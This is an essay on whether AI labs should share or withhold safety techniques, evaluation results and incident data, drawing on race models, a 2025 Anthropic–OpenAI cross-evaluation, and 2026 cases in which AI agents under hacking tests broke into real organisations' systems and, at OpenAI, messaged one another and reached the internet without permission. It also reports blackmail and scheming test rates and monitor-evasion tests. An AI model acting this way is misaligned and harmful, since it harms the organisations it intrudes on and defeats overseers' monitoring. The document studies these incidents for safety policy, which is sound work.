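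The lower row is an extreme case. Labs train different models on different data and adapt the techniques they borrow, so a flaw that ruins one system may leave another intact. But failures are unlikely to be independent even without sharing, because frontier labs already build similar models with similar training methods, and researchers move between labs. Withholding one technique therefore makes the industry's systems only slightly more varied.

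Bostrom doubted that many competing AIs would protect people. The AIs might serve their own purposes rather than ours, and he noted that other hominid species did not benefit from having many modern humans compete with one another. Several systems could also fail through their interactions, as trading programs did in the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010. Even if the systems reached a balance, it might not last. Yudkowsky also doubted that the first safe system could withstand an unsafe superintelligence. People who share these views have little reason to sacrifice safety at each lab for the sake of having a variety of AIs.

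Containment is more plausible for the failures labs have had so far. When an agent breaks into another company's computers, engineers can shut it down and defenders can use other models to look for the damage. But a monitoring model with the same blind spot as the agent may miss the attack. A lab could avoid this by monitoring its agents with a model that another company trained differently, but it would need to know something about that company's methods to tell whether they were different.

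Labs can also limit the damage from a shared flaw by using more than one technique. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend defence in depth, the engineering principle of layering several protections so that a weakness in one does not defeat them all. If a lab adds a rival's published technique to its own methods instead of replacing them, it benefits without ending up with the same protections as the rival.

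## Withholding evaluations and their results

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. To test whether its model could break into a hospital's network, for example, a lab decides which tools the model gets, how many attempts it may make and what counts as success. It then builds practice networks with known flaws, runs the model on them and records how often it gets in. The lab can disclose the method, the practice networks and the success rate separately, and it has a different reason to withhold each. People can learn from the method how to draw a dangerous ability out of a model. The practice networks lose their value as a test once models have trained on them. The success rate can show rivals how strong the lab's next model is.

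Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, wrote in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) that much of the alignment testing of models happens inside companies like theirs, which publish it late or not at all. They thought this created blind spots.

### How a lab runs the test

A regulator who knows the method can repeat the test on the same model, and a rival lab can run it on its own model. Small choices in the method, such as the number of attempts, can change the conclusion. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, so two labs could measure the same ability and disagree about whether the model is harmless or dangerous.

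The case for closure concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show abilities that it doesn't show when simply asked. Evaluators do this by writing better prompts or giving the model extra training. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) warned that the same techniques could help a malicious user of a similar model. It urged particular caution with techniques that had taken creativity, expert knowledge or long experiments to find. Such techniques would help people in the "Goldilocks zone" most.

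Publishing elicitation methods can also help honest competitors. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. A lab that found a similar technique while testing for dangerous abilities would have a capability insight, and publishing it could greatly help other labs.

But most of a method isn't elicitation, and a lab can publish its scoring rule, number of attempts and threshold for concern without helping an attacker much. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) makes a similar distinction for government AI safety institutes. It recommends that the British and American institutes share evaluation standards and software with other countries' institutes by default, but decide case by case whether to share detailed methods that include the tasks and elicitation techniques.

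A claim that a model cannot do something is only as reliable as the attempt to make the model do it. If a lab reports that its model failed to design a weapon but keeps its elicitation methods secret, outsiders can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the lab tested it poorly. Someone outside the lab therefore needs to know those methods, even if the public doesn't.

The risk is smaller for tests of what a model tends to do. A scenario that checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced is of little use to a criminal. Anthropic has published the materials for a test of this kind, along with SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing.

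### Test items that stop measuring anything

The case for withholding test items is stronger. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include published questions and answers, so a model may pass a test because it remembers the answers. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a developer could also train on the items deliberately to pass an external audit, and compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars were programmed to emit less during tests. Items that test for dangerous abilities pose a further problem, because somebody could use them to train a model in those abilities.

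The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows that publishing a test can undermine it, but also that some of a test's problems have other causes. Models have to fix problems from real open-source software, and automatic tests then check the repairs. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI released an audit concluding that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

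OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. This contamination inflates scores. It is a direct result of using public problems, and it gets worse as more people discuss them and post solutions.

The audit also found tests that reject correct solutions, which make scores too low. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found such tests in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, the 59.4% is weak evidence about the rest, and the sample was unlikely to include problems with tests that are too easy to pass.

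Publication did not cause the faulty tests. A secret benchmark can contain the same mistakes, and fewer people are able to find them. Faulty tests and memorisation can also hide each other. If a test accepts only a repair that uses a detail the problem never mentions, a model that has not seen the original repair will usually fail. A model that has memorised it will pass, so a high score may be better evidence of memory than of skill.

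Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers and auditors keep some evaluations private. A tester could publish half of the items and keep a similar half secret. If a model did much better on the public half, it would probably have memorized those items. Outsiders could still check the published items for mistakes. The tester could replace the secret items from time to time and publish the old ones.

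Private test items are hard to keep private. An outsider who tests a model over the internet has to send the items to the company that runs it, and the company could keep a copy. Items can also lose some value without leaking. If developers repeatedly discard models that fail a test and keep those that pass, they may come to favour training methods that produce models good at passing. Shevlane and colleagues feared that over many years this could select for models that only appear aligned.

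This argument for secrecy applies equally to a lab in last place, and it doesn't require anyone to end the race. It also justifies withholding very little, since a lab can keep its questions secret and still publish the method, a few examples and every score.

### Racing when everyone knows the score

Publishing a result can do harm by showing that something is possible. Shevlane and colleagues recalled the saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it could be built. A lab that announced its model had invented a new kind of cyberattack might lead others to put money and talent into copying the attack, even if the lab withheld every technical detail.

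The other worry is that results tell rivals who is ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied this with a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down:

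score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. If its safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Only the winner can cause a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success.

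Teams choose the level of safety that serves them best, given what the others will do. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could win by going just below 0.5. That would give it a nearly even chance of success, whereas losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, where the other team can no longer gain by undercutting it. The leader then wins, with a 70% risk of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could have taken every precaution.

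In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example were 0.5, the leader's safety level would be 0.6. The other team would have to lower its own safety level to 0.3 to win. It would gain nothing by doing so, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own, and a 30% chance of succeeding itself is therefore worth no more to it than a 60% chance that the leader succeeds.

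When teams know only their own capability, a strong team expects to win and can be careful, while a weak one cuts precautions. When teams don't know their own capability either, they all choose the same level of precaution. The following risks of disaster are for two teams and come from putting numbers into the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
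|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

A higher maximum capability makes differences in capability matter more and cutting precautions help a team less, so the risk falls in every column. It falls more slowly with full information, when the teams know each other's capabilities. With an enmity of 1, a team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if that capability is below 2, so a careless team can win only if both teams are below 2. The probability of this is 25% when the maximum is 4 and about 6% when it is 8. With full information, the leader cuts precautions whenever the two teams' capabilities are within 1 of each other. The probability of this is 44% when the maximum is 4 and 23% when it is 8.

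Full information is safer in only one row, where the teams are half-friendly and differ little in ability. Adding teams increases the risk under full information, which roughly doubles to 45% with five teams instead of two, an enmity of 1 and a maximum ability of 4.

This appears to be an argument for labs to hide their results, but it depends heavily on assuming that the highest score always wins.

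### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of this set-up for a race between two states but let the weaker one win by luck. They added a number, *m*, for how decisive a small advantage is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead in score))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. If a state's score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is about 52% when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the older one.

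Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when enmity is high and a small lead nearly settles the race, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. When luck plays a larger part and small leads matter less, public knowledge is safer. In the case they plotted, with an enmity of 0.9, the change came at an *m* of 6.

States that know they are close in capability cut precautions because a small gain in performance could decide the race. If luck decides much of the race, that gain is hardly worth risking a disaster, and both states quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mostly from weak states that fear a stronger rival and can't find out that the rival is weak too. A slightly larger role for luck does less to reassure them. Ignorance of one's own capability is still at least as safe as private knowledge, and Armstrong and colleagues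 thought AI research in 2013 was close to such ignorance because nobody knew how hard the problem was. This is little help to a lab that tests its models every week, because it can't return to that ignorance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their findings with military history. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built its own quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Secrecy had made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was. Sputnik is their example of the opposite danger. Its public launch in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later.

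These cases show that both effects are possible, but they hardly test the model, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it and the Soviet boasts were false information rather than simple secrecy. The missile case is still a useful warning to a lab that hopes silence will calm its rivals, because those rivals may imagine something worse than the truth.

### When benchmarks already show who is ahead

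Neither model covers a race in which every competitor can partly see how capable the others are, as the frontier labs can in 2026. Anyone with an account can test a released model, and the leading labs can tell from the frequent changes at the top of Epoch AI's index that they are close. In both models, knowledge of capabilities does the most harm when competitors are close. If one lab stopped publishing scores for its released models, the others would still know that the race was close.

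Results on unreleased models are different, because rivals cannot run the tests themselves. In the race models, a lab has some reason to keep these results quiet if they show a narrow lead and its rivals believe a narrow lead will be decisive. So far the lead has changed hands too often for a narrow lead to look decisive. But a lab that expects AI to speed up its own development may think the next small lead will keep growing, and in the race model this is the belief that leads a state to cut precautions. The case for hiding capability results therefore gets stronger as more labs expect runaway progress, whether or not they are right.

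Both models also end once there is a winner, much like the 2017 plan. If labs don't intend to stop one another, the loser's system matters too. In an extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, overall safety depends partly on the loser's precautions. This makes the race more dangerous under every information condition, because each state's precautions slow it down just as much but provide only part of the safety. When enmity is 1, neither state knows its capability, and the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, each state chooses at most half the safety it would choose if only the winner's mattered, unless it was already well above the level needed for full precautions. For the frontier labs, this dependence on the loser's precautions may matter more than whether they publish their scores.

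The models leave out most of the reasons people want evaluation results. A government can't respond to a danger it doesn't know about, and Anthropic's promises to slow down under certain conditions require evidence about its competitors. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which makes agreements harder to reach. They also suggested more sharing when enmity and differences in capability are low. Their paper doesn't support a general rule that labs should hide what they find.

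### Reporting results in coarse form

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues drew on Emery-Xu and colleagues' worry about races, and added that a lab might rush out its own product if it learns that a competitor's is coming. As a compromise, they suggested that developers tell one another about alignment problems more freely than about capabilities.

Under their illustrative policy, a developer would promptly report an unexpected or important alignment problem. It would describe the model's training only in outline, unless a particular class of training methods was causing the problem and others needed to know which one. The developer would report only that a model had passed some threshold for dangerous capabilities, set high enough to reveal little, and would wait until deployment to say more.

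This is sensible but has limits. A lab can warn others that a certain way of rewarding a model taught it to lie about its work without revealing how well the model writes code. But warnings can't always be separated from information about capabilities, since a report that a model evaded an elaborate monitoring system also shows that the model is capable. And a high threshold for disclosure protects commercial secrets by delaying the warning.

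Withholding details until deployment has become a bigger problem since 2023, because labs now use strong models internally before release, and a pause like Anthropic's prolongs that period. A rule of waiting until deployment could keep the details secret for as long as a lab considers its model too dangerous to sell, which is when other people most need them.

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) called for earlier warnings. Both worked at Apollo Research, one of Google DeepMind's outside testers. They found that the companies' voluntary frameworks mostly led to disclosure at deployment or later. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish the system card, which describes the model's risks and tests, until August.

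One proposal is to break each dangerous capability into "precursory" capabilities, the simpler skills it requires, and to arrange these in zones leading up to a red line. In the proposal's example of scheming, an early zone contains the ability to reason about oneself and about the existence of oversight. Later zones contain the ability to reason that oversight needs undermining, to hide one's goals, and then to hide them under strong oversight. The red line is gaming evaluations without anyone noticing. When a precursor first appeared in testing, before deployment, the developer would report it to a government AI safety institute. The institute would protect the information more strictly as the model moved towards the red line, classifying it if necessary, and would exchange it with institutes abroad.

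Pistillo and Stix argued that giving results to a neutral institute answers much of Shevlane and colleagues' worry about races, because the institute could keep the results from competitors. That seems right for competing companies in one country. An institute is less obviously neutral between countries, particularly now that American officials talk about winning the AI race. Early zones may also be too easy to enter. Any good model in 2026 can reason about itself, so the institute would learn almost nothing from a report of that. The scheme is most useful in the middle zones, where a finding is still news and there is time to act on it.

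Thurnherr disagreed about sharing between countries. She sorted information into three tiers by whether it was commercially sensitive and whether a leak could advance capabilities or threaten national security. She put pre-deployment evaluation results in the most restricted tier if an institute would be sharing them before the model's release. The institute might share them with a trusted ally but not with the whole international network. After deployment, the same results would move to the middle tier, where the decision depends on how detailed they are and how the developer is likely to react. She feared that companies would stop cooperating with an institute that was careless with their secrets.

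Thurnherr's caution has little downside when a danger stays within one country. The downside is greater if several labs in different countries are about to build the same dangerous ability, since foreign institutes would hear of it only after somebody had released it. An institute could reduce this problem by sharing a coarse warning early, such as that some developer has reached a certain zone, while withholding the scores and the developer's name. Thurnherr similarly thought institutes might share reports of cyberattacks on labs in less detail.

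Thurnherr also warned against sharing so much that every institute runs the same tests. As with a shared safety technique, one blind spot would then affect all the institutes, and their matching results would look like confirmation.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI tested those two Claude models alongside its own.

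Each company gave the other access to models it had already released and switched off some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests. They showed each other the results before publication. Each company designed and ran its own tests, so neither had to hand over its full method or its complete set of questions, though the questions it used passed through the other company's servers.

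Anthropic relied most on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that invented situations and played the people in them. The auditor held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, and a second Claude model scored them. Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than expected to help with clearly harmful requests, including advice on planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In a separate test, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models, so the figures aren't comparable with those for the others.

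OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions over a user's. Both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000 on one test of guarding a secret password. In tests of factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more. OpenAI also ran each model 100 times in each of 13 situations designed to tempt it into scheming. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and the two companies' models showed almost no difference.

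Both companies warned against comparing the results closely, with good reason. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming tests against its own smaller models, and Anthropic had designed the blackmail scenarios around known weaknesses of Claude. A model may do well on a rival's test partly because the rival didn't design it to find that model's faults. Anthropic also ran many of its tests through a text-only setup designed for Claude, which probably explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of transcripts.

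OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden answers, show why it helps to examine the answers as well as the scores. On 60 forbidden questions, each with about 20 variations, the Claude models seemed to do slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. When people at OpenAI read the answers, they concluded that most of the apparent difference came from errors by the automatic grader, which tended to mark polite redirections as failures. A rival that saw only the scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whose safeguards were better.

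The exercise left out the material with the strongest case for closure. It covered no unreleased models, and GPT-5 was not yet available, so neither company learned much about the other's next system. Anthropic couldn't use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning, and its tools didn't work with o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. It gave no figures for strategic deception and self-preservation because its auditor often failed to carry out those scenarios properly. The tests also examined models rather than products, which have further safeguards.

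Even so, each company published unflattering findings about both itself and its competitor, and neither seems to have lost much by it. OpenAI thought that common standards and testing software would make such exchanges easier, and saw a role for government institutes. Bowman and colleagues welcomed the precedent but expected coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because these take a lot of organising and testers must learn how another company's models work. They expected more from openly releasing test materials, and in some cases results, for others to use as they like. Open release would reach far more developers than a private exchange, but future models could then train on the test items.

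## Withholding incident data

Incident data records real harm, near misses and unauthorised behaviour by AI systems, along with the cause of each incident and the response to it. If an agent under test logs into a stranger's database, for example, the record would identify the model, its instructions and any safeguards the lab had switched off. It would also describe what the agent accessed or changed and how the lab noticed and stopped it.

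Incident data is easier for other labs to use than a safety technique, which may need a lot of work to suit their models and whose benefits they must take partly on trust. An incident has already happened, and anyone running the same set-up can check for the same fault that day. They usually learn nothing that would help them build a stronger model, since knowing that a test network had internet access by mistake does not help anyone design a better training run.

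The causes of an incident can be more sensitive than the basic facts. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether an agent deceived people, whether copies of it colluded, and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Investigating the last of these could reveal how a lab trains its models. METR acknowledges that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. A lab with secret training methods therefore has a reason to delay or limit what it discloses about causes, but little reason to withhold what happened, when and to whom.

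### The cases of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents from four American developers entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Most were taking tests of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The table gives the main dates, with "Unclear" for any that nobody has firmly established.

| Case | Event | Lab knew | Told those affected | Told a government | Public |
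|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | unclear | 21 July |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI and a website, in a test by Irregular | probably May | 29 July | by 4 August | unclear | 4 August |
| Anthropic and three organisations | from April | 24 July | from 27 July | not stated | 30 July |
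| Meta and one company | probably May | late July | unclear | unclear | 5 August |
| Google and three companies | May | late July | yes, date unclear | yes, date unclear | 18 September |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to credentials that its agents had collected. When they contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July, the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

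The Medicare case took much longer. An unreleased OpenAI model reached non-public statistics held by Australia's national health insurance system, though no personal health records, according to OpenAI. The company learnt of this in August and reported it on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Government papers covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that officials saw the email the next day and that the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). The announcement came 98 days after the breach, which OpenAI took about 55 days to discover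 and another 29 to report, and the Australian government took the remaining 14 to make public.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found all three incidents within a day of starting to look, when the earliest was already about three months old. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed anything.

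Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after journalists had found them. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach the same day in a statement that Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) called brief and vague. Google confirmed its three cases on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google had told the companies concerned, and a spokesperson said it had also notified authorities.

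The table is certainly incomplete. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a running list of what he calls accidental cyberattacks, including several that outsiders discovered (Willison 2026). In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation investigated in October and found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis and tried to exploit one of its tools.

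In most of these cases, the labs took longer to discover an incident than to disclose it. Anthropic took months to notice its first incident, then published it within six days. A promise to disclose everything would have made no difference during those months, because the company didn't know about the incident.

Other organisations also needed about six days for a first account. The *Incident Report* (2026) of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes unauthorised activity that AISI detected in one of its own tests on 28 July. AISI published its findings a week later. The time an investigation takes therefore does not easily explain Google's seven weeks of silence, and Google did not give that as its reason. The company said the incidents had not warranted an announcement.

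### Who knew about Irregular's mistake

Irregular is an Israeli company that builds simulated networks in which AI models practise hacking. In the spring of 2026, some of these networks had internet access, although the company and its clients believed they had none. Several of the fictional targets were hard to reach or shared a name with a real business, and the models went after real systems instead.

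All four labs were clients of Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed in September that their breaches were the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic dates its earliest to April, so a warning about that incident could have reached Google before Gemini entered anyone's systems.

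Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, called the repair "actually very straightforward" in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, and blamed the problem on human error and time pressure. If Irregular had learnt of the problem in April and told its clients, it could probably have prevented the Google case and perhaps the Meta one.

But nobody seems to have been able to give the warning. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew of the faulty set-up until Anthropic found it in July. If so, secrecy did not cause the later breaches. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular had not read their records of the April runs carefully enough. Outsiders can't fully check this account, since Bloomberg found in November that Lahav had released few technical details. He also said the problem was solved on "the same day where everything happened", which doesn't fit incidents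 in both April and May unless he meant the day Irregular found out.

Meta's case is harder to classify because its date isn't firmly established. The same reasoning applies if it happened in May, as Constantin reports, but might not if it happened later in the summer.

Disclosure helped once a company had an incident to report. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The announcement prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests two days later. Anthropic went through 141,006 runs and told Irregular on 27 July what it had found. Irregular alerted OpenAI on 29 July and Google at about the same time. Within roughly ten days, OpenAI's announcement had led to the discovery of forgotten breaches at four labs, including a second one at OpenAI. It also led to the repair of a fault that might otherwise have affected every test Irregular ran in August.

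Anthropic learned from the Hugging Face attack that this kind of incident could happen unnoticed, which was enough to make it look for similar ones. This is the best evidence in the record for sharing incident data. It also partly corrects the idea that only people with the same set-up benefit, because the attack had a different cause and did not involve Irregular, according to OpenAI (2026), although The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) connects the two.

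AISI's experience is less encouraging, because OpenAI's warning evidently did not lead the institute to cancel its test or keep the agents offline. AISI began the test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, and gave the agents internet access so that they could work like real attackers. Over the next three days the agents took 19 unauthorised actions. An Anthropic model was responsible for most of them, and some were aimed at real people.

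A more specific warning might have worked better. AISI thought one possible cause of the incident was that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. Anthropic had by then seen its own models mistake real systems for part of an exercise, and concluded that clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have prevented this. It published that conclusion on 30 July, two days after AISI had stopped its test. If Anthropic had shared a rough version on the 24th or 25th, AISI might have rewritten its instructions in time. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a later incident that another organisation's earlier disclosure could have prevented, but AISI would have had to act within hours on a phone call about an unfinished investigation at another organisation.

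Google's silence between July and September probably put none of Irregular's clients at risk, since Irregular had already told the labs and says it had fixed the fault, but it harmed everyone else's understanding of the incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a spokesperson for Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether other clients were affected. By then, Google had known for about a week that it was affected. The public kept hearing about separate breakouts by different models, when much of the trouble came from one supplier. Constantin points out that these two problems call for different remedies.

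Google's cases are also useful to compare with Anthropic's, because several labs' models had in effect taken the same faulty test. Google says Gemini stopped each time it recognised a real company's systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the same thing and carried on, while a newer Anthropic model stopped. Anthropic rightly warns that its three incidents were not a controlled experiment, but researchers would learn more about why some models stop from eight incidents than from three.

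Labs that buy tests from the same company could ask for incident data in their contracts. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that if an evaluator discovers a faulty configuration months after testing, the evaluator should be able to tell each client whether that client's runs used it.

### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

The clearest missed opportunity to prevent a later incident occurred within a single company. OpenAI's report describes agents leaving messages for one another on an internal system from mid-May. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the access.

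A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the system failed, responders found a much more serious compromise, took the system offline and made repairs. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that, at the time of the repairs, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand that the agents were communicating or what that meant.

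Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The team's observation in late May came before both the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack, so an investigation then might have prevented both. But it might have made no difference, given that the responders knew in early July that agents had taken over an important internal system and still restarted the tests within two days.

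This matters for research closure because Yudkowsky's "adequate" level requires a project to silo information from members who don't need it. A researcher who sees agents exchanging odd messages may not know that the security team needs to hear about it, and the security team can't request a report it doesn't know exists. OpenAI does not blame a secrecy policy for what happened, but tighter silos would make this kind of mistake more likely. Even a lab that closes its research should therefore let its staff share incident reports freely with each other.

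Outside investigators have examined only part of what happened. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying the attack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues give their scope as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the warnings in May or the Medicare breach. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, which makes their report good evidence about the agents' behaviour during the attack. The public still relies largely on OpenAI for information about what its staff knew in May.

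### Crash data in the self-driving car industry

Makers of self-driving cars have had longer than AI labs to decide what to do with records of their failures, and they share little beyond what the law requires. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees at these companies who worked with crash and near-crash records.

The interviews revealed two main obstacles to sharing data. First, a useful dataset takes a lot of money and labour to build, and it contains much of what a company knows about making its cars safe. Even teams within one company were reluctant to hand data to each other. Second, the employees regarded safety knowledge as private property that gave their company a competitive edge, rather than as public knowledge.

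The study's twelve participants are too few to represent the industry, and it explains why companies keep incident data private without measuring how many crashes sharing would prevent. But keeping the data makes commercial sense, because self-driving car companies sell safety more directly than almost any other business. A company can use a recording of a cyclist doing something unexpected in training and testing, while a competitor without it may not get similar data until one of its own cars has an accident.

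Much of the incident data from 2026 is less valuable to a competitor. A lab gains no customers by being the only one to know that a supplier's test network was faulty. The full transcripts are more valuable because they can help a lab train its models. Anthropic says that one model fell short of ideal behaviour when it persisted in carrying out an attack, and that the company will focus more training on this problem. A lab with thousands of examples of such behaviour can probably train it away faster than a lab with none.

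The car study therefore suggests that labs will be more willing to describe an incident than to share the records behind it. Anthropic did roughly this when it published a detailed account, promised one lightly redacted transcript, and discussed giving METR access to the rest. It said it withheld transcripts to protect the organisations its models had broken into. That is a better reason than competition, but other labs still go without those transcripts.

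Sandhaus and colleagues suggest sorting safety knowledge into public and private parts and finding ways to pay companies for preparing data. The sorting looks easier for AI incidents than for crashes, because the facts other labs need most urgently (which setup failed and how to check for it) usually fit on a page.

### How aviation and nuclear power share near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

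The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral intermediary. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a report of something that went wrong or nearly did.
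2. Analysts read it and may telephone the reporter for details.
3. They remove the names and anything else that could identify the people involved.
4. NASA warns whoever can fix an urgent hazard, and adds reports to a public database.

The FAA does not use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation another way, it generally waives the penalty for anyone who filed a report within ten days, if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident.

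People have sent in about two million reports, which suggests that the protection persuades them to talk, but that count doesn't measure how many lives the reports saved. NASA cautions that voluntary reports can't be used to determine how often a problem occurs. American airlines did become much safer, and a joint government and industry group credited its work with an 83% fall in the risk of death on commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. The group used incident data to choose its priorities, but cockpit warnings and training also improved in those years, so the share due to reporting is unknown.

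The nuclear industry also learned the danger of withholding incident data. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that built the reactor urged his colleagues to warn other customers, but they had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake and about half the reactor core melted.

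American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, because they understood that an accident at one company could shut down all of them. The institute inspects plants, shares lessons from each plant's mishaps with the others and keeps its assessments confidential. Emergency shutdowns became far rarer over the following decade, although the government also tightened its rules during that time.

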